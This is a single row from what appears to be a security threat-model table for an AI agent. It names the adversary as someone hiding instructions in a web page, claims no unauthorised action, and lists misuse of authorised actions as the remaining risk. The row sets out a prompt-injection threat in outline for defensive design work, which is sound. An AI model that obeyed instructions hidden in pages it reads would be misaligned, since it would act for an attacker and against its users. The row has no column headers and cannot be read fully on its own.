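| No unauthorised action | Someone who hides instructions in a web page | Yes, in a test environment | For actions the system cannot take | None for those actions; otherwise length of the text | Misuse of authorised actions |
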